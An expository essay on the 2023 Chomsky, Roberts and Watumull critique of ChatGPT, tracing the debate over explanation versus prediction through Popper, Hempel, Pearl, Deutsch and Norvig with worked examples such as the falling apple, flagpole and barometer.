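# Ian Roberts, Noam Chomsky and Jeffrey Watumull on explanation versus prediction in large language models

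## The 2023 essay and its example of the falling apple

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. ChatGPT runs on such models. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times. They argued that such systems lack the most important part of intelligence, the capacity to explain. They granted that machine learning can describe and predict, but held that an explanation also covers what would have happened under other conditions and what could not happen at all. Their example was an apple that someone drops.

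Many linguists regard Noam Chomsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Arizona, as the founder of modern linguistics. He is best known for universal grammar, the theory that humans are born with a capacity for language that limits which grammars a child can acquire. Ian Roberts has been professor of linguistics at Cambridge since 2000. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Ian Roberts* page, he works within Chomsky's framework on how the grammars of the world's languages differ. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the university, lists him as director of a project on the social impact of AI communications technology. In 2023, Jeffrey Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit, a research and development company in Honolulu. According to the Hawaii Book and Music Festival's *Jeffrey Watumull* biography, his aim there was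 "human-style AI".

Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull signed the essay jointly and attributed only one part of it to a single person, Watumull's chat with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable. The press treated the whole essay as Chomsky's. Bove's report in Fortune the same day, *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (2023), credited most of the quotations to him with the words "Chomsky wrote". Roberts appears never to have said publicly which parts he wrote. He later endorsed Mendívil-Giró's *Artificial Knowledge of Language* (2026), a collection of papers on language models and linguistics, for its overview of the "issues (and non-issues)" they raise, but did not mention the essay. Watumull and Chomsky had made an earlier form of the argument in *Rethinking universality* (2020), a chapter written to celebrate Roberts. They complained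 there that machine-learning researchers had redefined a successful theory as one that merely approximates or classifies data. So it would be a mistake to credit Roberts alone with the 2023 argument.

### ChatGPT and next-word training

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following February it had become the fastest-growing app in history, according to Bove. The essay also covers two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Sydney.

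Training a model of this kind goes roughly as follows. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters. In English they average about four letters, so that 100 tokens make some 75 words, as Mendívil-Giró explains. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network returns a probability for every token that might come next. The program then checks which token really came next and nudges the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so as to raise that token's probability. For a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training pushes down the quantity

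$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The higher the probability the network gave to the tokens that followed, the smaller the sum. The formula has no terms for causes, truth or falling bodies. A network might still come to represent them because doing so helps lower the sum, and much of the dispute is about whether that happens.

Chomsky and colleagues describe this kind of learning as memorising, but the network must also estimate probabilities for word sequences that nobody has written. Mendívil-Giró notes that there are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe, so a table of stored frequencies would be useless for most sentences.

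ChatGPT also went through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and those ratings guide further training. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona (2025) describe both stages. Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, distinguishes "base models", which haven't had this further training, from commercial systems like ChatGPT. The essay's description of a machine that extrapolates the most likely response fits a base model better than it fits ChatGPT.

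### The argument

Chomsky and colleagues begin with the human mind, which they say works from small amounts of information and looks for explanations, whereas a statistical engine finds correlations. A young child unconsciously and quickly builds a grammar from very little speech. Linguists reconstruct the same grammar slowly and deliberately by asking why some sentences are grammatical and others are not.

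Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull then distinguish explanation from description and prediction. Description and prediction state what is, was and will be the case. Explanation adds "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case". Machine learning, they write, deals in description and prediction and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws". People do propose mechanisms, and may be wrong about them. The three writers count this in favour of human thought, because a guess that could be false can be criticised, and correcting errors gradually narrows the range of what one can reasonably believe.

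Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull conclude that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", because a system that lacks the rule behind a pattern will extend the pattern by surface resemblance. Their example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which they thought a program might well misread. They also conclude that predicting the motion of bodies without anything like Newton's laws is "pseudoscience", even when the predictions are correct. To support this, they appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued powerful, improbable theories over probable ones.

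If the predictions are superficial and dubious, they should go wrong, and anyone can check whether they do. The charge of pseudoscience rests entirely on a view of what science is for, and correct predictions could not count against it because it applies even if the predictions are correct.

### The apple

Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull build their five-part example from a simple observation. It helps to ask what would count against each part.

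| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The apple falls." | Description | This apple stays where it is |
| "The apple will fall if I open my hand." | Prediction | The hand opens and the apple does not fall |
| "Any such object would fall." | General law | Some similar object, once released, does not fall |
| "because of the force of gravity" | Cause | Evidence that something else makes it fall |
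| "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity." | Counterfactual | Evidence that it would have fallen anyway |

Chomsky and colleagues call the third statement a "counterfactual conjecture", but strictly speaking it is a general law. A counterfactual is about a case that did not occur, such as what this apple would have done if something had been different. The law covers both actual and merely possible releases, so it *supports* counterfactuals. From the law, we can infer that the pear still in the bowl would have fallen if somebody had dropped it. An accidental generalisation does not support such inferences. Even if everything on a certain table is made of wood, a steel spoon would not have been wooden if someone had put it there.

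The distinction matters because the law and the final counterfactual require different knowledge. "Any such object would fall" varies the object but leaves gravity in place, so a system with many records of dropped things could arrive at it by extrapolation, without any account of why things drop. "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity" is about a case without gravity, and no record of apples dropped in kitchens contains such a case. Asserting it on good grounds requires some idea of what the falling depends on.

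The essay compares two theories of why apples fall. Aristotle held that they fall because earth is their natural place, and Einstein that they fall because mass bends space-time. Both theories fit the law that any such object would fall when released at the Earth's surface, but they differ on what would happen if the planet were shifted to one side. On Aristotle's view, the apple would still fall towards the planet's old position, the centre of the cosmos, where heavy things belong. On Einstein's, it would fall towards the planet's new position. A good predictor may well supply an explanation if an explanation need only contain the general law. But if an explanation must also cover the case of the shifted planet, success with ordinary apples isn't enough.

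Chomsky and his colleagues ask that an explanation make a claim about causes that somebody could criticise, but the claim need not be true. They say outright that human explanations can be mistaken, and they offer "the force of gravity" and "the curvature of space-time" as interchangeable endings to their sentence about the falling apple, although gravity is not a force in Einstein's theory.

Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull do not report testing the apple example on ChatGPT, so it illustrates their argument but gives no evidence about what the program could or could not do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI, defended the essay in March 2023, but conceded in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that its treatment of falling apples was anecdotal and short on nuance. He added that ChatGPT's output varied so much that single examples proved little for either side.

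### Possible and impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues argue that universal grammar limits children to learning languages of a certain kind, whereas programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one that no child could acquire as a native language. Watumull and Chomsky hold that the rules of real languages operate on the nested structure of phrases, not on the linear order of words. A language that formed every negative by putting a marker after the third word of the sentence would therefore be a candidate for an impossible language.

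If a network learns two kinds of language equally well, it can't explain why children end up with one kind and never the other. As a theory of human language, it excludes nothing, so no fact about which languages people speak could support or refute it.

Chomsky restated this as a point about physics in an email that Marcus printed at the end of the same article. He wrote that a physical theory that describes both things that happen and things that can't possibly happen, and cannot distinguish between them, is "no contribution to physics, understanding, theory, anything", and that language models are in the same position. He called the fault irremediable because if the models improve on real languages, they will also improve on impossible ones, so progress only makes the flaw clearer. In an interview that April, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), he said the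 models' "minor flaw" was that they need astronomical amounts of data, where a child has very little, and their "major flaw" was their inability to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) still make the same objection in *Large language models are not about natural language*.

The analogy with physics confuses a learner with what it has learned. An untrained network that could learn any language is like a blank notebook in which one could write any physics, good or bad. After training on English, the network gives "the apple falls" a far higher probability than the same three words in reverse, so it does distinguish some strings from others. Chomsky and colleagues could reply that a low probability is still not an impossibility; they write that systems of this kind "trade merely in probabilities that change over time".

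The essay also changes what it means by "impossible". An apple hovering in mid-air would break a law of nature, but a language that no child could acquire would not, and Chomsky allowed in the email that adults might master such a language as a puzzle. The essay's further example, that machines can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, involves a claim that is simply false. A system might learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones and still give accurate answers about apples. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether language models do learn both kinds of language with equal ease.

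### Three questions in one

Much of the quarrel over the essay comes from its authors' treating three questions as one:

1. Can a language model state correct explanations and counterfactuals?
2. Does training on prediction give it an internal model of causes?
3. Does a predictive model explain anything to the scientists who use it?

Question 1 is about output. One can ask a chatbot what the apple would have done without gravity and mark the answer. Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull make a claim about output when they describe the missing capacity as the ability "to say" what could and could not be the case, and any reader with a chatbot account could have tested it the day the essay appeared. The claim was risky because chatbots are trained on text that includes physics books, and predicting the next word in a textbook's account of free fall already means producing parts of an explanation.

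The sentence about positing no causal mechanisms bears on Question 2, which is about what goes on inside the network. Taken literally, that sentence describes the training method, and a trained network may acquire things that the method does not build in. Good answers don't prove that it has, though. Marcus compared the case to a broken clock, which is right twice a day without any working representation of time. He pointed out that psychologists look instead at errors and at how far a skill extends. His example was Minerva, a language model that managed two-digit arithmetic but failed altogether at four-digit multiplication. He took this as a sign that it was matching stored examples and didn't understand what multiplication is.

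Question 3 concerns the people who use the model. Suppose a network forecast the path of every falling body exactly, but physicists could not decipher how it worked. They would know where each body was going to land, but no more than before about why. The criticism "pseudoscience" is directed at this situation, as is a remark Chomsky made in 1963, which Watumull and Chomsky quote, that a program that generates the sentences of a language has no scientific interest in itself unless it sheds light on what distinguishes languages from arbitrary sets of strings. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, the philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt answer question 3 the other way. They hold that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of language insofar as they can capture its "modal structure", roughly the pattern of what is possible in it and what is not. Chomsky's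 complaint was that the models cannot supply this pattern.

The answers to these questions can differ. A chatbot might correctly recite that apples need gravity to fall while having no internal model of causes, and a network might contain an excellent model of causes that nobody can read. Chomsky's email concerns question 3, so he could write that better performance would change nothing. His objection would still apply to a chatbot that answered every question about apples correctly. Better performance could count against the essay's claim that the predictions will always be superficial and dubious, because that claim is about the predictions themselves.

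## The philosophy of science behind the claim, 1934 to 2024

Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull quote Karl Popper to support their charge of pseudoscience and their preference for improbable theories. The other half of their argument, that an explanation must cover what would have happened under different conditions, belongs to a later debate. That debate began in 1948, when two philosophers proposed that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and others looked for counterexamples.

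### Popper on improbable theories

Popper argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, he heard Einstein lecture as a young man, was briefly a Marxist, and volunteered in a clinic of the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's critical spirit struck him, and he found none of it in Marx, Freud or Adler. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled that a Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, even in what the paper left out. No observation can refute a theory that fits whatever happens. Einstein's theory, however, implied that starlight passing close to the sun bends by a definite amount, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse might have measured a different amount.

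He measured how much a theory says by how much it rules out, and this is why he linked good theories with low probability. For any two claims A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

because every case in which both hold is also a case in which A holds. Take one throw of a die. "It will be even" has probability 1/2 and rules out three outcomes. "It will be four" has probability 1/6 and rules out five. The second claim includes everything in the first and adds to it, so it has more ways of being wrong. Newton's theory is in the same position compared with "dropped apples fall", since it also covers the moon and the tides. Someone who wanted only to be right would do best to predict that the die will show some number or other.

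Popper did not value improbability for its own sake. The prediction that the next thousand throws of a die will all be fours is very improbable, but it is worthless. *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, a sympathetic criticism, sums up his rule as requiring the best theory at any time to have both the highest empirical content and the best record of surviving attempts to refute it.

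Chomsky and his colleagues use Popper against machines that work with probabilities, but Popper was concerned with the probability that a theory is true, whereas a language model estimates the probability that a word comes next. After "force equals mass times", any decent model will put nearly all its probability on "acceleration", even though Popper argued that a universal law like this one has probability zero in an infinite universe. A more probable sentence can even express a less probable claim. "It will be four" is a likelier string of English than "it will be an integer multiple of two", although it is a more specific prediction about a die roll and so less likely to be true. A system that favors probable words therefore need not favor cautious theories.

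The word "pseudoscience" is also a poor fit by Popper's criterion. When a network forecasts where a thrown ball will land, the forecast can be wrong, and a ball that lands somewhere else counts against the network. Popper objected that the Marxists and Freudians did not expose their theories to refutation in this way. The training method might have fitted any data, but the trained network still makes definite forecasts.

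Popper's argument against instrumentalism, the view that theories are merely tools for making predictions, would have served the essay better. When a prediction fails, someone who treats the theory as a tool will just note where it doesn't work, while someone who treats it as a claim about the world has to ask what is wrong with it, and may find a better theory by asking. This gives scientists a reason to want more than correct predictions without implying that correct predictions are bogus.

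### Hempel, Oppenheim and the flagpole

Popper's account of causal explanation also makes him an awkward ally, because it gives explanations the same form as predictions. He wrote in 1934 that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from universal laws and particular starting conditions. In his example, a thread that can bear only one pound breaks because somebody has hung a two-pound weight on it. Anyone who made the same deduction before hanging the weight would have predicted the break.

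Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim turned this into a general thesis in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). An explanation, on their account, is an argument of the form

$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E$$

where the $L$s are general laws, the $C$s are particular conditions and $E$ describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically, the deduction must really need the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. If we already know that E happened and go looking for the premises, we are explaining. If we have the premises first and derive E, we are predicting. The difference lies only in what the reasoner knows at the time. By this standard, the law that any such object would fall, plus the opening of the hand, already explains the fall of the apple.

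Other philosophers soon found arguments that fit the form and explain nothing. The best known concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the shadow has length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan \theta}$$

With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, as a surveyor might, using the same law and true premises. But this second deduction doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height.

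Similarly, a falling barometer needle is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both.

Some explanations would also have made poor predictions. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed to paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but no doctor could have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Hempel continued to hold that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but by 1965 he conceded that it was open to question whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

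These cases support the essay's distinction by showing that a prediction can be correct, reliable and derived from a true law without explaining why the thing happened. They don't show that good predictors in general lack explanations, since someone who computes the shadow's length from the pole's height can both predict and explain it.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

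The flagpole equation does not show what depends on what. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. He judged what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most like our own in which the first event does not occur. For the barometer, that means a world with the same weather up to the moment when the needle would have dropped, but in which some small thing makes it stick. The storm still comes, so the needle's drop did not cause it.

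In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward based his account of explanation on interventions. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding whatever normally fixes it, and affects the outcome only through that variable. An explanation shows how the outcome would change under interventions, which Woodward described as answering a "what-if-things-had-been-different" question. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole unchanged. On this account, one explanation can be better than another because it answers more of these questions. Einstein's account of the apple, unlike the bare law of falling, answers the question about the displaced planet.

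The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the mathematics, mainly in *Causality* (2000). He distinguishes three probabilities: that of an outcome given that we *observe* something, that of the outcome given that we *do* something, and that of the outcome having occurred if events had gone differently.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose that pressure is low on a fifth of days, and that low pressure always lowers the needle, which otherwise stays up. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.9 and other weather with probability 0.05. If we see that the needle has fallen, we know the pressure is low, so

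$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle down}) = 0.9$$

Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down by hand on a day about which we know nothing else. The position of the needle no longer tells us anything about the pressure, and we have to average over both kinds of weather:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle down})) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

That is simply how often storms occur. Pushing the needle has no effect on them.

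If we ask instead about a needle that stays up, we get three different answers:

| What we know or suppose | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| We observe that the needle is up | 0.05 |
| Someone wedges the needle up, whatever the weather | 0.22 |
| The needle fell and a storm came; what if someone had wedged the needle up? | 1 |

The last answer is 1 because the fallen needle shows that the pressure was low that day, and wedging the needle would not have changed the pressure or anything else about the storm.

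The example also provides the best argument for the essay's position. A rival theorist could think that the needle controls the pressure and the pressure brings the storm. Using the same numbers, this theorist would give every combination of needle, pressure and storm the same probability as we do, so no weather log, however long, could favour one theory over the other. The theories differ only on the probability of a storm when someone pushes the needle down, which is 0.22 on our theory and 0.9 on the rival's. A theory can therefore predict the log perfectly and still be wrong about what causes storms.

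Answering a counterfactual question can require even more knowledge. After a storm on a low-pressure day, we might ask whether it would have come anyway at normal pressure. Out of a hundred low-pressure days, 90 have storms, and about five of the same hundred days would have had storms at normal pressure. Those five might all be among the 90 or all among the other ten, so the probability that this storm would have come anyway is between 0 and 5/90 (about 0.056). No experiment that only counts storms at each pressure can narrow that range. We would have to know more about how storms form. The apple is an easier case because no apple would fall without gravity, so anyone who knows the effect of removing gravity also knows the counterfactual.

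How far this applies to language models depends on their training data. A weather log contains only observations, but a large body of text also contains reports of people who moved a barometer's needle and watched the sky, and textbooks that say barometers don't cause storms. Pearl's distinction shows that predicting observations is not enough for causal knowledge, but it doesn't settle what a system can learn by predicting what people have written about causes.

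### Deutsch on explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper and a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that falsifiability is too weak a test. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. Someone could refute that story by sailing to the southern hemisphere and finding summer there, but a believer could easily replace it with another in which Demeter drives the warmth south. Deutsch concluded that a good explanation is *hard to vary* while still explaining what it is supposed to explain.

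Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two ways the myth is easy to vary. One can swap in other gods without changing any prediction, or change the story to fit any data. The modern explanation allows little of either. The Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year, and the seasons in the south must be the reverse of those in the north. One cannot drop that consequence and keep the explanation of the northern seasons.

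The criterion is persuasive in examples like this but hard to state in general. Any explanation can become any other with enough additions and deletions, so one has to decide beforehand which changes to allow. Elton noted that nobody had formalised the idea and suggested two measures, one based on how many rival models of the same kind give the same predictions, the other on how much a model must change to handle new kinds of data. He also treated explanations and predictive models as one class, since both take in observations and produce predictions. In that framework they differ in "reach", Deutsch's word for how far a theory holds beyond the cases that prompted it. So even a sympathetic reader of Deutsch need not accept the essay's view that prediction and explanation differ in kind.

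Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, distinguishes explanation from prediction more sharply. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi made 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres before losing it in the glare of the sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss adjusted six numbers until a calculated orbit fitted the observations, and so predicted where Ceres would reappear. Habaraduwa contrasts this prediction with Kepler's explanation of how planets move. But Gauss took the form of the orbit from Kepler's laws and used the data only to fill in the six numbers. By the essay's standard, Kepler's laws themselves look more like description, because they give the shape and timing of orbits without the force that Newton later added. Whether a piece of science counts as an explanation can therefore depend on whether it is compared with a table of positions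 or with a deeper theory.

### What the essay's co-authors took from these ideas

In their 2020 chapter for Roberts, Watumull and Chomsky criticise machine learning, citing Popper and Deutsch for the view that scientists select and analyse data as evidence for or against explanations they have already conjectured. They also discuss Deutsch's claim that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. The argument is that a universal computer can run any program, and a theory is a kind of program. If the human mind is a universal computer, and everything has a theory that explains it, then the mind can explain everything.

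As it stands, this argument applies equally to a laptop with unlimited memory. Watumull and Chomsky recognize that a mind that produced all possible explanations, true and false, would still have to find the true ones, which is as hard as the original problem. They therefore require "limits on admissible hypotheses", a phrase they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Three years later, Chomsky and colleagues applied the same idea in the essay when they complained that ChatGPT and similar programs are "unlimited in what they can 'learn'".

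Here they differ from Popper. As Elton notes, he left the origin of conjectures to psychologists because the truth of a conjecture doesn't depend on its source. On that view, a hypothesis from a language model would deserve the same tests as one from a physicist. Peirce's limits help explain how people arrive at good guesses so quickly, but they aren't a reason to reject a good guess from another source.

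Watumull and Chomsky thought machines might be able to explain. They contrasted current systems with programs based on generative grammars, which they said people were "finally" building, and referred readers to Oceanit, Watumull's employer. Oceanit says he leads the development of one such system, the Noetic Mathematical Engine, so he had a professional stake in the comparison.

In the chapter, Watumull and Chomsky follow the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in treating a theory as a program that reproduces the data. They hold that a theory is better, and explains more, the more it compresses the data. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 need only a one-line program, whereas a thousand random digits need a program about as long as the list. The idea goes back to Leibniz, and Roberts helped revive it in "Leibnizian Linguistics", a 2015 paper with Watumull. In *Simplicity and the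 form of grammars* (2021), Chomsky takes from that paper a remark by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who credits Leibniz with the point that the notion of a law is empty if laws can be as complicated as we like. Some curve passes through any scatter of ink spots, so saying that the spots obey a law is informative only if the law is simple.

Chomsky also shows why counting symbols is too crude. The grammatical rules X → YWB and X → YW together make B optional after YW. If X → BWY replaces the first rule, the pair no longer expresses any generalisation, but it still contains seven symbols. Chomsky's remedy is a bracket notation that shortens the original pair to X → YW(B), which has four symbols, but can't shorten the other pair. He regards the choice of notation as an empirical hypothesis about language, so how well a grammar compresses the data depends on prior assumptions about which patterns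 are real.

Compression is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary. Deutsch denied that simple explanations always meet it, and gave the counterexample "Demeter did it", which Elton quotes. Watumull and Chomsky could answer that these three words reproduce no temperatures or dates, so a program based on them would have to list all the data separately and would compress nothing. This reply seems fair, but it means judging an explanation by how compactly it reproduces observations, and a network trained to predict can also do well by that standard.

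Gärtner (2023), in *Merge vs. "Lerge"*, disputed the 2015 paper's claim that Leibniz had anticipated Merge, the operation that in Chomsky's theory combines two linguistic items into a set. Watumull and Roberts (2023) replied in *Rebuttal to "Merge Is Not 'Lerge'"*. They defended their mathematics, but added that their analysis would stand even if they had misread Leibniz, because they read the past as art lovers do, for what is of value to them now. The essay seems to use Popper in much the same way. This is a legitimate way to find ideas, but it means that Popper's authority can't settle whether the essay is right.

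Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, gives the fullest statement of the philosophy by any of the three. He defines thought as the process of conjecture and criticism, and cites the 2023 essay for the claim that people, but not current AI systems, explain events by considering what else was possible and, above all, what was impossible. His example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed why. A walker leaves each area as often as they enter it, except at the start and the end, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Repeated failures would support the prediction that the next walk will fail, but they wouldn't show that success was impossible.

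On causation, Watumull sides with Lewis and Pearl against the "Humean approaches" he finds in statistics and machine learning. Lewis is an odd choice of ally here, because he took his counterfactual account from a sentence of Hume's and called his own metaphysics Humean. Watumull admits that his own sense of causality is "quite idiosyncratic". He places causes outside time and treats the network of proofs in Euclid's geometry as a causal graph. An arrow in Pearl's graphs means that setting one variable would change another, which doesn't fit Euclid's proofs because nobody can set a theorem to false and see what happens to the rest. Pearl's and Woodward's accounts are more useful than Watumull's for the essay's apple example.

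His definition of thought suggests checking whether a machine makes guesses, finds the errors in them and revises. But this may be hard to see, as a story he retells from Popper shows. Bertrand Russell once showed Popper a manuscript with many pages free of corrections, while Popper's own drafts were full of them. Popper guessed that Russell had tried out almost as many versions as Popper did, only faster and perhaps unconsciously, and Watumull agrees. If Russell's clean pages could hide this trial and error, then fluent text from a language model is not evidence that the model skipped it.

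## Objections that prediction and explanation cannot be separated, 2009 to 2026

The flagpole and barometer examples show that a correct prediction need not explain anything. The 2023 essay depends on the stronger claim that a system built to predict comes no closer to explaining as its predictions improve. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons to doubt this claim, some of them long before ChatGPT.

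### Judging explanations by what they predict

By the late 1960s, most philosophers of science had abandoned Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 thesis that explanations and predictions share a logical form. Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), argued that they had overreacted and stopped asking how the two were related. She noted that when Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he cut a paragraph that traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force".

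Douglas proposed that explanations are tools for thinking up new predictions, which then test the explanations. If we think low pressure brings rain, we can predict rain wherever the pressure is low. Some of those places stay dry, so we add temperature and moisture to the explanation. On her account, an explanation need not have predicted the event it explains, but it must lead to some further prediction that could fail. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots describes causes, but nobody could use it to predict whether other animals should have spots.

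She insisted on this for two reasons. First, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, because hindsight and overconfidence can produce it for stories people would never have constructed beforehand. Second, a scientist who already has the data can adjust a theory to fit them, which is impossible with data that nobody has collected yet. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) made a similar case against the modeller Joshua Epstein, who wanted predictive capacity to play only a minor role in evaluating explanations. In *State of the field* (2013), Magnus and Douglas granted that scientists could in principle get the same assurance without successful predictions, but thought they rarely can in practice.

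This makes prediction necessary but not sufficient for a scientific explanation. Douglas calls the falling barometer a lousy explanation of the weather. Chomsky and colleagues want explanations that people can criticise, and a guess with no consequences gives critics nothing to test, so they could accept her whole account.

On her account, explanation also helps scientists work out what to repair when a prediction fails, which a bare predictor cannot do. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could keep Newton's laws and look for another planet, and they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case the law was wrong. Someone with only a table of past positions would have known little more than that the table was wrong.

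A harder problem for the essay is that Douglas values explanations because human minds are limited. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can calculate every event in the universe, would have no reason to ask why. Perhaps a good enough predictor would make explanations unnecessary for us too. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, discuss the closest real case, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. It predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, with about 90 percent average overlap with the shapes found by experiment, but it did not explain how proteins fold. Biologists still wanted to know how the parts of a folded protein move and how to design drugs that turn it off. AlphaFold2 couldn't answer those questions, as the demon could have. People have a practical reason to want explanations as long as predictors are good at some questions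 and useless for closely related ones.

### Norvig's answer to Chomsky

At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models of language. Chomsky answered that the field had a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, wrote a long reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (Norvig, 2011).

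Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he took it as evidence that a model has got something right. He denied that treating accurate modelling as scientific success was new. Scientists gather facts and make theories, he argued, and neither activity gets far without the other. He looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged all of the work to be more about modelling the world accurately than about insight, though he warned that he might be biased. The count seems weak evidence in any case. One of his examples, a paper on better electrodes for light-emitting diodes, can report measurements without explaining them because other people have already worked out the physics.

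His example of gravity is better. Newton's law gives the force between two masses as

$$F = \frac{G\, m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

and physicists estimate the constant $G$ from noisy experiments. In that sense Newton's law is a trained model, and Norvig doubted that Chomsky would object to it. So the objection cannot be to fitting models to data as such.

Norvig identified the real disagreement using a distinction that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001 between two cultures of modelling. Data modellers assume that nature follows a fairly simple formula and use data to estimate its few unknown numbers. Algorithmic modellers fit whatever complicated function predicts new cases well, without expecting its form to match anything in nature. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the first group, but he defended the second. He argued that conclusions drawn from a simple formula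 are about the formula, and may be wrong if it fits nature badly. Several formulas may also fit about equally well, which leaves no way to pick the true one. The two rival theories of the barometer suggest what can be lost by giving up on finding the true form.

Norvig found that the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79 percent of the time in a trillion words of English. Adding "except after C" lowers its accuracy to 75 percent, because of words like "science" and "ancient". A big table of letter sequences would do much better than either rule, though he conceded that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

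Norvig had also tested Chomsky's old example "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody had written it before the 1950s. He trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it gave the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order. Even a simple predictor can therefore generalise to grammatical sentences absent from its training data, although this doesn't show that it has learned the rule that makes them grammatical.

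Norvig's most useful example for the essay is about handshakes. When $n$ justices of the US Supreme Court convene, each shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes is $n(n-1)/2$, because each justice shakes $n-1$ hands and adding these up counts every handshake twice. One can also look up the number in a table for zero to nine justices, which ends at 36. Norvig held that the formula and the table are the same theory because they give the same answer in every possible case. If we prefer the formula, it must be for another reason, such as that it would still work if Congress added a justice.

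A good extrapolator could handle a tenth justice without an explanation, though Chomsky and colleagues could reply that explanations are for such cases. The entries in the table rise by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, so the next should be 36 + 9 = 45, which agrees with the formula. The pattern fails in another of Norvig's cases, a hockey game after which players shake hands only with the other team. Anyone who knows why the formula holds can see that $m$ players meeting $n$ opponents make $mn$ handshakes, with no halving, but this cannot be inferred from the numbers in the table.

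Norvig is less fair when he compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television presenter who had said that nobody can explain the tides. Laplace had explained them by the pull of the sun and moon. Norvig took O'Reilly to be asking why the moon or gravity exists at all, a question Norvig thought science cannot answer. But Laplace's explanation would meet the standard in the 2023 essay, which gives "because of the force of gravity" as an example of an explanation.

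### Language models and Ptolemy's astronomy

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach and are themselves a theory of language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that the models predict and that prediction is not explanation. They compared the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and accounted for the planets' movements with circles upon circles. Copernicus's theory, which put the sun at the centre, at first fitted the observations less well, so astronomers who cared only about fit would have had no reason to pursue it.

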